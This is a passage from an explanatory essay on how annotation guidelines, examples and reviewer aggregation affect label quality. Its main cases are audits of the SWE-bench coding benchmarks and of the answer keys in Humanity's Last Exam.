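Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional annotators about what causes problems in their work. Among the 298 who passed attention checks, poor instructions were the most common complaint, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Annotators have an obvious reason to blame the instructions rather than themselves, but an analysis cited by *Thomson* (2026) supports their complaint. It found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unaddressed edge case, in 77% of the guidelines it examined for human evaluation in language research.

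The surveyed annotators also expected both detailed text and pictures to improve their work, but the experiment supported this only for pictures. Annotators' complaints can help a project find problems, but the project still has to test the solutions.

### Precise rules and vague standards

Longer instructions may not help if they leave out the criterion that decides the label. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested this in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, using the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. For example, a rule sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, whereas a standard forbids "excessive speed" and leaves people to decide what that means.

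The researchers recruited 307 people online through Prolific to judge whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. The standards group read only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. The rules group read that the entrance must have no steps, that a doorstep of up to 2 cm was acceptable, and that any ramp must have a handrail. A third group received incomplete rules, which mentioned steps, small doorsteps and safe ramps but gave no height limit or handrail requirement. The instructions stayed on the screen throughout.

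| Instructions | Accuracy | Annotators who said the instructions "helped a lot" | Images that annotators had trouble with (average of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85.6% | 56% | 14 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 40% | 16 |
| Standards | 74.9% | 43% | 18 |

Rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over standards, while incomplete rules raised it by only 1.9. Guidelines written as rules can do little good if they omit the details that settle difficult cases.

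To see how much effort mattered, Laux and colleagues offered half of the participants a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50 base pay, for getting eight out of ten randomly selected images right. Those who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds against 2.47), but their accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher (80.1% against 78.2%). Annotators with rules spent 15% longer than those with standards (2.95 seconds against 2.56), and their accuracy advantage was much larger.

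The bonus significantly improved accuracy only in the rules group, which reached 86.7% at an average of 3.4 seconds per image. Spending longer on an image was also associated with a larger accuracy gain in that group than in the others. This makes sense, because annotators cannot apply a handrail requirement they do not know about, however careful they are. The experiment does not fully separate understanding from effort, since rules also give people more to check, and a larger bonus might have had a larger effect.

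The experiment's measure of accuracy has a serious limitation, because one of the researchers set the correct answers using the same text that the rules group received. If a participant in the standards group reasonably judged that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, the scoring would have counted this as an error. The results therefore show how well each version conveyed the researchers' intended classification, which is the aim of a prescriptive task, but not which version led to the best judgements about access.

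Annotators did not seem to notice the missing handrail requirement. Although 203 of the 307 received instructions without it, only 21 of all 307 called their instructions unclear or very unclear. People who don't know a criterion exists have no reason to report it missing, so asking annotators whether they understand a guideline is a poor substitute for a quiz or gold items. Misreadings can also be systematic. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares labels from an expert, students, crowdworkers and a language model, reports recurring misinterpretations and attributes them to ambiguous guidelines, but does not test alternative wordings.

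### Opinions, a short definition and a full guideline

Röttger and colleagues studied descriptive and prescriptive instructions by randomly assigning 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. All of them judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. The researchers expected disagreement because they chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech. They were given a link to detailed guidelines and asked to disregard their own feelings. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but was not asked to disregard their feelings. Instead of the guidelines, they saw only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as a post that is abusive and targets a protected group, or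 someone for belonging to one.

| Group | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with full guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group received a question about criteria and a short definition, but its members agreed no more than people giving their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with few instructions rely on their own views. The full guideline probably explains most of the prescriptive group's higher agreement, but the request to disregard personal feelings may also have contributed.

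A detailed text seems to have made a large difference here, whereas in the surgery experiment it made none. One plausible reason is that most people know roughly what a surgical instrument looks like but disagree about what counts as hateful, and a guideline can settle that disagreement. It is hard to predict agreement from a guideline's length alone. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports agreement among professional annotators on four tasks, and the task with the longest guideline (27,529 characters) had the lowest agreement. At least four annotators chose the same label for 44.8% of its items, compared with 86.1% for a task with a 9,236-character guideline. But the items in the task with the longest guideline were also much longer, averaging 2,700 characters against 160, and may have been harder to label under any guideline.

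Röttger and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy. The published agreement and kappa imply that the prescriptive group used one label about 83% of the time and the other about 17%. The majority votes of the earlier annotators had divided the same posts evenly, so at least about a third of the new labels must contradict those votes. Determining which set is better would require a separate check of the labels against the intended policy, including the posts on which everyone agreed.

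### The cost of examples

Examples can clarify a guideline, but people may copy them too closely. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose questions were written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared a few words or a phrase, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the items the crowdworkers wrote. In one benchmark, all three example questions about event duration used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the resulting test questions.

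Questions about duration would often use "how long" anyway, so the researchers ran a small experiment. Ten graduate students in language technology wrote questions following the instructions of two benchmarks, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with the examples and 38% of those written without them. For questions about whom or what a phrase refers to, "what is the name" appeared in 32% with the examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that relevant training does not prevent copying.

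Such copying can make an AI system look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks, the smaller models scored about 7% higher on questions containing the dominant pattern than on the rest, and the larger models scored about 3% higher. Those models are now old, so the gaps may be different today.

Adding more examples may not stop annotators from repeating patterns in the instructions. In five of the benchmarks, which had relatively many examples, the dominant pattern was even more common in crowdworkers' responses than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples instead. A project can build a pool of them, show each annotator a different random sample, and check whether the results repeat patterns from the instructions.

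Parmar and colleagues studied people who write questions rather than people who label them. Annotators choosing between "flag" and "no flag" cannot copy an example's wording, but they might give weight to an irrelevant feature of it. If every flagged example in the chatbot company's guideline concerned headaches, a doctor might become stricter about headaches and overlook similar dangers involving other symptoms.

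### Choosing borderline and contrasting examples

The choice of examples also affects how much annotators learn from them. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) used the question "Is there a dog in this image?" and two similar questions about fake dogs and toy dogs. Each question had two intended meanings, which made six tasks. In one task, wolves and foxes counted as dogs because the imagined client wanted to train a system to avoid animals. Nine crowdworkers completed each task under each of five conditions.

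| Examples added to the instructions | Accuracy, averaged over the six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Randomly chosen images | 78% |
| Ambiguous images | 86% |
| Names of ambiguous concepts, such as "robot dog" | 89% |
| Ambiguous images and names | 89% |

Random examples are often easy cases that annotators would have labelled correctly anyway. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, accuracy was 70% without examples, 66% with random images and 90% with ambiguous ones. Annotators also applied the examples to related cases. The instructions showed no stuffed toys, but after seeing that a robot dog did not count, annotators correctly rejected stuffed toys every time, compared with 22% of the time without examples. A guideline may therefore not need an example of every difficult case.

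Short names worked at least as well as pictures, which partly conflicts with the surgery experiment. For wolves and foxes, accuracy was 44% with ambiguous images and 74% with names. A picture does not always make the relevant feature clear. For example, someone who sees a wolf marked as a dog may take it for an unusual breed. Names probably work well for familiar things such as robots and cartoons, but a blurred surgical instrument is harder to describe. Each condition had nine workers, so the differences between pictures and names are uncertain.

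Crowdworkers also helped find the ambiguous cases. One submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the name "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term can refer to small breeds as well as children's toys, a reading of their question they had not anticipated. When workers could see what others had found, 14 of 15 submissions were valid examples of ambiguity, compared with 9 of 15 when they worked alone.

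For the chatbot company, a good set of examples would show both labels for the same topic:

| Topic | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Headaches | Recommends rest for a sudden, violent headache | Recommends rest for a mild headache after a day at a screen |
| Diabetes and eyesight | Advises a patient with sudden loss of vision to wait a month | Leaves out the yearly eye examination |

A doctor can't get these examples right by associating one topic with danger. Each should come with a short reason, such as "delay could cause permanent harm" or "belongs in a routine check-up", so the doctor knows which feature decides the label. The answers should also vary in length and tone within each column. The company could then test its doctors on gold items about other topics, such as chest pain or vaccinations, to see whether they had learned the rule or only the examples. This approach combines Parmar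 and colleagues' advice on variety with Pradhan and colleagues' findings on ambiguity, but neither team tested the combination.

### How far the results apply to specialists

Radiotherapy provides some evidence about specialists, because radiation oncologists outline the tissue they intend to treat. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2017) reviews attempts to make these outlines more consistent. In a cervical cancer trial, a picture atlas raised the average number of outlines that complied with the protocol from 1.8 to 2.7 out of 4. In a rectal cancer study, four radiation oncologists outlined the target area for ten patients before and after adopting a shared guideline, and an index of their agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.69.

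The guideline in the rectal cancer study also changed what the doctors outlined. According to the original paper, *Dosimetric impact of inter-observer variability for 3D conformal radiotherapy*, the average volume fell from 380 to 137 cubic centimetres. Random slips would not explain such a large shift in one direction, so the doctors appear to have changed their idea of what belonged inside the outline.

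Guidelines help less when specialists already agree. *Harmonization of the Volume of Interest Delineation among All Eleven Radiotherapy Centers* describes a project in northern France in which doctors outlined three prostate cancer cases, discussed the results, chose shared guidelines and outlined the cases again. Agreement did not improve on the case where it had been good from the start. *Variability in target delineation of cervical carcinoma* cites a study of six radiation oncologists with more room for improvement, in which the largest outline for a patient was at first 3.7 times the volume of the smallest. When the doctors followed a protocol at least three weeks later, the ratio fell to 2.0.

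These studies compared the same doctors before and after a change, without a control group, so practice or discussion could explain part of the improvement. They still make it likely that specialists, like crowdworkers, benefit from clear criteria and pictures. How much they benefit is harder to predict, because specialists have professional habits that may conflict with the instructions. Chang and colleagues point out that published guidelines for gynaecological, prostate and anal cancers put the lower border of the same group of lymph nodes in three different places. They think a clinician used to one method could easily keep using it whatever a trial's protocol specified. Better examples also won't help specialists who skip the guideline, as some did at Google.

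Laux and colleagues suggest that specialists may sometimes do better with standards than with rules, because standards let them use their expertise. That could be true if a project wants each doctor's best medical judgement and rules would oversimplify it. But if the chatbot company wants its doctors to apply a single safety policy, a vague standard would let doctors A and B go back to their different thresholds.

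## Software engineers screening the SWE-bench coding benchmark

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can repair real software. It consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. In each task, a coding agent (an AI system that can read files, run programs and edit code) receives a project's code and the text of an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The agent writes a patch (a set of edits to the code), and a computer grades it by running tests that the agent has not seen.

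The grading is automatic, but someone has to judge whether each task is fair. The tests come from the programmers who fixed the issue, so they may check details of that fix that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a user's report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores an option called "copy". The hidden test requires a warning that the option is being phased out, in the exact words the programmers chose later. An agent that made the option work instead would fail.

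In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python screen SWE-bench tasks. It published the developers' guideline and all their labels, so other researchers could check how the developers had applied the guideline.

### The guideline and the onboarding tests

The developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They judged whether an experienced engineer could make a meaningful attempt using only the code and the issue text, and whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out a scale from 0 to 3 for each question, shortened here:

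| Rating | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some gaps, but a sensible interpretation exists | Accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | May reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

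A rating of 2 or 3 on either scale meant the task was unsuitable. For the tests, the decision therefore depended on whether a rejected solution was "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable". The guideline linked to one example task for each rating but did not define either term. In Laux and colleagues' terms, this was a standard rather than a rule.

Other parts of the guideline were more precise. Developers were told not to open external links or read the discussion below the issue, because the agent would not see them. They had to look for function names, variable names and error messages that appeared in the tests but not in the issue. They also had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters, estimate how long the fix would take, report any other major problem and rate their own confidence.

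Vague issues may have looked clear because developers opened the original fix before they rated the description. They then had to imagine an engineer who had never seen the fix, but someone who already knows it can easily overlook details missing from the description.

Before the campaign, OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks for onboarding tests. Every prospective annotator had to pass these tests and received detailed feedback, much as Google's doctors did. Developers did not need to know the projects they judged, but they had time to study the code. OpenAI does not report giving any developer the same task twice without telling them, so the labels don't show how consistent each developer was.

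### When the most severe label wins

Three developers separately labelled each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

Suppose each developer wrongly flags a sound task 20% of the time and misses a flaw 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. A sound task stays only if all three developers pass it, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so this rule removes about 49% of sound tasks. A flawed task stays only if all three miss the flaw, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the rule keeps about 6% of flawed tasks.

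| Rule | Sound tasks removed | Flawed tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides | 20% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 35% |
| Most severe of three | 49% | 6% |

The rule suits a project with tasks to spare, where excluding flawed tasks matters more than keeping sound ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict. In 38.3% of tasks, at least one developer flagged the description as too vague, and in 61.1% at least one flagged the tests as unfair. Counting other major problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. From these it kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and drew the rest at random to make a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

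With the best supporting software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set had a higher proportion of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the filter had removed tasks that no system could solve fairly.

The 6% figure assumes that the developers miss flaws independently. If instead nobody notices 30% of the flaws, and each developer misses one in seven of the others, each still misses 40% overall (0.30 + 0.70 × 1/7), but 30% of flawed tasks pass all three reviews. If half the tasks were flawed to begin with, the filtered set would be 23% flawed, compared with 6% if errors were independent. Adding more developers would hardly help, because they would overlook the same flaws.

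Shared errors improve the other figure, however. If developers tend to wrongly flag the same sound tasks, the rule removes fewer than 49% of the sound tasks.

People are likely to share blind spots when they have the same training, read the same guideline and have seen the same solution. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) offers some evidence. Two researchers reviewed the tasks on which OpenAI's three developers had agreed. They rejected 148 of about 660 unanimous verdicts that the tests were fair, typically because the tests demanded an exact error message that the issue did not give, a problem the guideline had warned about. They also rejected 34 of about 1,050 unanimous verdicts that the description was clear, typically because essential information was behind a link.

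However, some of the rejected labels may have been right. One of the paper's examples is a test from Django, a framework for building websites, that requires an error message containing "invalid int value". Python's standard tool for reading commands produces that message by itself, so a correct fix would probably match it. In another example, the missing information was in an embedded image. After the campaign began, OpenAI told annotators to assume that such images would be visible, so developers who labelled before and after this clarification may have followed different rules.

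### Low agreement in two teams

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha from OpenAI's published labels. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests, and for the descriptions they give 0.24 in one passage and 0.21 in another. All three values are far below the 0.67 they treat as the minimum for reliable labels. They had reduced the four ratings to "keep" and "remove", so minor differences between a 0 and a 1 did not lower the values.

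The filter often relied on a single developer's objection. According to counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, all three developers flagged the tests as unfair in only 321 of the roughly 1,040 tasks where at least one did. All three flagged the description as vague in only 61 of about 650. These counts and the alpha values imply that only one developer objected to the tests in about 400 tasks, and only one objected to the description in 410 to 450. A majority vote would have removed about 640 tasks for unfair tests and 200 to 240 for vague descriptions.

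Two developers gave matching verdicts on about 77% of descriptions and 72% of tests. Alpha was still lower for descriptions because developers flagged them less often, which made chance agreement higher.

The low agreement might be due to the difficulty of coordinating 93 people. Oliva and colleagues, who were building a dataset at the technology company Huawei, tried the same rubric with only seven annotators, all software engineering researchers with at least three years' experience of professional development. The annotators spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and explanations, meeting daily to resolve conflicts and refine their guideline.

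The team then labelled 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection, over seven weeks. Two people labelled each task, and the team met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. The work took about 882 hours, and every annotator reported significant burnout. Weekly alpha never reached 0.67, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for descriptions and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests.

These results make it unlikely that poor training in OpenAI's campaign was the only problem. The researchers knew software engineering, had studied the rubric closely and talked to one another often, but they still disagreed about what counted as a clear issue or an adequate test. Each weekly figure covers an average of only 120 tasks, so some of the variation between weeks is chance, but the consistently low figures are harder to explain by chance.

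Annotators disagreed partly because they lacked knowledge of specific projects. Agreement about tests was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, which the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the fourth week, when annotators worked on SQLGlot, which they did not know well. They had up to two hours to study a new project, along with AI-written summaries, but Oliva and colleagues concluded that this was not enough.

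Knowing a project matters because its conventions can settle details that an issue leaves out. If every similar function returns an empty list when it finds nothing, a regular contributor may consider that behaviour obvious, while a newcomer may call it an unstated requirement. An annotator can't determine which view is right from general Python skill alone. The comparison between projects doesn't isolate the effect of project knowledge, though, because discussing pydantic beforehand also gave the team a chance to agree on how to apply the rubric. Isolating it would require regular contributors and outsiders to label the same tasks after the same training.

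### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

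OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the original fix. In 26, they checked for extra functions that the description did not mention, and the other 7 had miscellaneous problems. All 82 had passed the 2024 filter, so none of the three developers who originally screened each task had rated its description or tests above 1.

One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. Under the 2024 guideline, developers were supposed to look for unstated function names. This task is therefore stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than the disputed error messages, although the developers may have noticed the name and judged that most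 engineers would choose it.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the overall rate is probably higher, because the other 362 tasks were not audited and a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly identified the version of Django that had introduced it.

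Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated a lower rate of invalid tasks the year before. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. They had tried to be strict, but noted that someone who relied more on a project's conventions might find fewer flaws.

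The two audits covered different tasks, and OpenAI used more reviewers. More reviewers find more flaws but also raise more false alarms. If six independent reviewers each wrongly flagged 20% of sound tasks, 74% of those tasks would get at least one flag. The second team's check was essential for catching these false alarms, but OpenAI does not report how many flags that team rejected. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the company published its findings but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the reviewers' agreement as Oliva and colleagues did for the 2024 campaign.

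### Engineers and AI agents reviewing the same tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks in which people had added written requirements to each issue. Five months later, OpenAI audited its 731 public tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

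In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement from their summaries. The agents could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts. In the other, five software engineers examined each task after training on the benchmark's aims, the fault categories and difficult cases. They formed their own view before reading the AI analysis. They then chose a category and severity, gave concrete evidence for their choices, and passed disagreements on for further review.

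The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI reports these as 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, but they are 70% and 87% of the 286 tasks that the reviewers examined. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the other 445.

OpenAI concludes that the agent review caught the same broad problems as the engineers but undercounted them. The engineers may equally have been too strict. The numbers resemble those of doctors A and B, who applied different thresholds, and a higher count doesn't show which threshold is correct. The engineers' judgements about the type of fault overlapped with 74% of the categories the agent review assigned. The largest gap concerned tests that check too little, which let incomplete patches pass. This fault was the engineers' most common choice on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The agents' use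 of failed attempts may explain some of this gap, because these can expose tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lax.

The engineers' review and the agent review both found many broken tasks. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The two reviews are not a clean comparison of people and machines, because a researcher decided the outcome of the agent review and the engineers eventually saw the AI analysis.

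Automatic labellers had looked less capable a year earlier. Oliva and colleagues built one, also called SPICE, and compared it with the majority verdicts of the developers who screened the benchmark for OpenAI in 2024. On 110 tasks, using the best model for each question, it matched 87.3% of the verdicts on descriptions and 68.5% of those on tests. A program that called every description clear would have done about as well on descriptions, matching roughly 86–88% of the majority verdicts on a typical sample.

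AI labellers also need to learn how to apply a guideline. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a Django task whose tests require the exact wording of a warning. The human annotators had called the tests unfair because the issue did not give the wording. Two coding agents searched the project, found other tests that required exact wording in warnings, and accepted this as normal. They had learned more about the project but followed its conventions instead of the guideline, as some specialists did at Google.

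The researchers then gave AI models short lessons drawn from earlier human labels, such as a reminder not to reject reasonable alternatives. On the Python tasks, one model's F1 score for spotting inadequate tests rose from 12.7 to 79.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of inadequate tests that the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The researchers used only tasks on which all the annotators had agreed, so the result gives little evidence about borderline cases.

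### From ratings to demonstrations

The campaigns asked reviewers for different things, so their flaw rates are not directly comparable.

| Campaign | Reviewers' task | Reviews per task | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | Rate clarity and fairness from 0 to 3 after opening the original fix | 3 | Most severe rating wins |
| Huawei team, 2025 | Apply the same scales to new tasks | 2 | Discussion in weekly meetings |
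| Audit of Verified, February 2026 | Report flaws in tasks that o3 often failed | 6 or more | Another team checks each flag |
| Audit of Pro, July 2026 | Choose fault categories and severity, citing evidence, before and after reading an AI analysis | 5 | Further review |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, October 2026 | Decide whether a specific AI claim about a fault is true, citing the line of code | 1, or more for high-priority claims | Further review by the project team |

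In the last of these campaigns, engineers answered a narrower question than the developers did in 2024. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI revised the 731 public tasks. AI audits raised claims about 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them, each in a programming language they used professionally. The instructions had to state any behaviour the tests checked, but did not have to reveal how the original fix worked.

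This is closer to a rule than the 2024 distinction between "unusual" and "perfectly reasonable" solutions. Starting from an AI system's claim could lead engineers to accept it too readily, but they rejected the claims for 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected claims were that the instructions gave away the solution.

When engineers rewrote an instruction, a different engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The team kept the new instruction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This removes the hindsight problem of the 2024 campaign, because the person testing the instruction does not know the answer. However, one passing solution doesn't prove that every reasonable solution would pass.

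Some repairs had clear effects. In one task, the tests expected the name of a Mac application without its ".app" ending, but the instructions did not say to remove it. No AI system had solved the task in the earlier runs. After engineers added the missing requirement, all five systems tested on it succeeded.

The revision also showed the limits of AI audits as a first filter. The team added unstated requirements to the instructions of 119 tasks, but only 25 of these repairs came from confirmed AI claims in the final audits. The other 94 came from a later review of the whole set. The team repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%) and kept 642, including the repaired ones. Of the 480, 247 had problems mainly with the grading software or its environment. Leaving those out gives 233 tasks, or 32%, which is close to OpenAI's figure of 30%.

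*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) shows how wording can change the threshold for flagging a task. Aggarwal and Hu asked two AI models to flag a task if they could describe any reasonable, correct fix that the tests would reject, even if most developers would make the choice the tests required. Under the 2024 scale, a developer could reasonably have given such a task a 1 and kept it. With the stricter wording, both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

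Aggarwal and Hu checked the models against tasks with strong evidence that they were fair or unfair. Both models flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had identified as unfair, and only 4% of those that annotators had approved and nearly all leading systems had solved. The models' agreement was high on these clear cases, with a kappa of 0.82, but fell to 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified, which includes borderline tasks. Running the same instructions again changed the joint verdict on only 6 of 138 tasks, which shows that the verdicts were consistent but not that they were correct. Similar evidence from hidden repeats is missing for OpenAI's developers.

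Aggarwal and Hu therefore ran the code as well. An AI model loosened test requirements that the issue had left open, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests on flagged tasks. Of these, 61% passed. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of previously failed patches passed, so some of the 61% may be incorrect patches that passed only because the tests were weaker. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so this check was not fully independent.

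*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar principle to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection that the Huawei team had struggled to label. The audit counted a task's tests as too strict only if an AI model wrote an alternative fix and the tests rejected it when run. It judged the tests too strict in 1,091 tasks, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of them. Reviewers can examine the rejected fix, but they still have to decide whether it is reasonable, the question that divided OpenAI's developers in 2024.

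## Specialists reviewing questions for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions on subjects ranging from the syllables of Biblical Hebrew to the tendons of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each question has a fixed answer, and an AI model checks whether a tested system's reply matches it. If the fixed answer is wrong, every system that solves the question correctly loses a mark.

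The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could follow their guideline perfectly and still approve a wrong answer, because it did not require them to check the answer in full. OpenAI's developers, by contrast, disagreed about how to apply their guideline for coding tasks.

### From submission to accepted question

The organisers wanted questions that the leading AI models of the time could not answer. A contributor submitted a question, its answer and a rationale (a written explanation of the solution). Several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model succeeded, since that might be a lucky guess. The version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports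 more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this filter.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose submissions in their own fields to review. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, the organisers, along with reviewers they had trained, approved the best of these. The organisers keep some of the approved questions private to detect models that have memorised the public ones.

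The earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the reviewers' instructions. A question had to have "an objectively correct, univocal answer", but reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version omits the five-minute condition and states that reviewers "were not expected to verify the full accuracy of each provided solution rationale". Their job was to judge whether the question fitted the guidelines.

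Reviewers did not have to spend more than five minutes checking each rationale, but they could take longer. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) wrongly describes this as an instruction to spend no more than five minutes. Few people can check a graduate-level solution in that time, so the exemption let reviewers confirm that a question was precise and difficult and trust the contributor about the answer.

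Contributors also had an incentive to write questions that the models would get wrong. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A contributor who had made an honest mistake would see every model "fail" and could easily take this as proof that the question was hard.

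### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong answers in the key. A model that answers one of these 50 correctly is marked wrong, so all 50 pass the filter. Of the 950 sound questions, 20% are too hard for the models, so 190 pass. The accepted set then has 240 questions, of which 50, or about 21%, have wrong answers in the key.

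More generally, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong answers and *p* is the share of sound questions that pass, the share of wrong answers in the accepted set is

e / (e + (1 − e) × p)

The table keeps *e* at 5% and varies the share of sound questions that pass. The last column shows the result if reviewers then find and remove half of the wrong answers.

| Sound questions that pass the filter | Accepted set with wrong answers | Same, if reviewers catch half of them |
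|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 21% | 12% |
| 10% | 34% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% | 34% |

The problem grows as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound questions, while questions with wrong answers are still accepted. With a 5% pass rate, more than half of the accepted questions would have wrong answers, even if contributors were no more careless than before. Reviewers who judge only wording and difficulty would barely change these proportions.

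The calculation slightly overstates the effect, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor, and the filter then rejects the question because it looks easy. This is more likely with popular misconceptions than with the obscure material typical of the benchmark.

The organisers later removed questions that were easy to look up. They searched for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, then checked these by hand. This step may have further increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys, since a model using web search will seldom match a wrong key, and so those questions would usually stay in.

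When every model fails a question, that can also be a sign that the answer key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well AI models reason about statistics, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the keys to 73 questions, both in a high-school exam. Other questions with very low scores were hard, or depended on an image or another question. Humanity's Last Exam used much the same signal, failure by AI models, to admit questions, and did not require a full check of the answer afterwards.

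### FutureHouse's audit

After the first release, Scale AI announced a "bug bounty" inviting the public to report significant errors. The bounty closed in March 2025, and the organisers finalised the set of 2,500 questions in April. That July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images.

According to Ríos, FutureHouse used its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent specialists to compare the benchmark's answers and rationales with published research. FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). The literature supported about half, and the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

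One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The benchmark's answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it and have measured none of its properties. It is predicted to be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it is unreactive enough to count as noble. Published tables of the noble gases on Earth, including one from 2002, leave it out. A chemist could make a strong case for radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, but that answer would be marked wrong.

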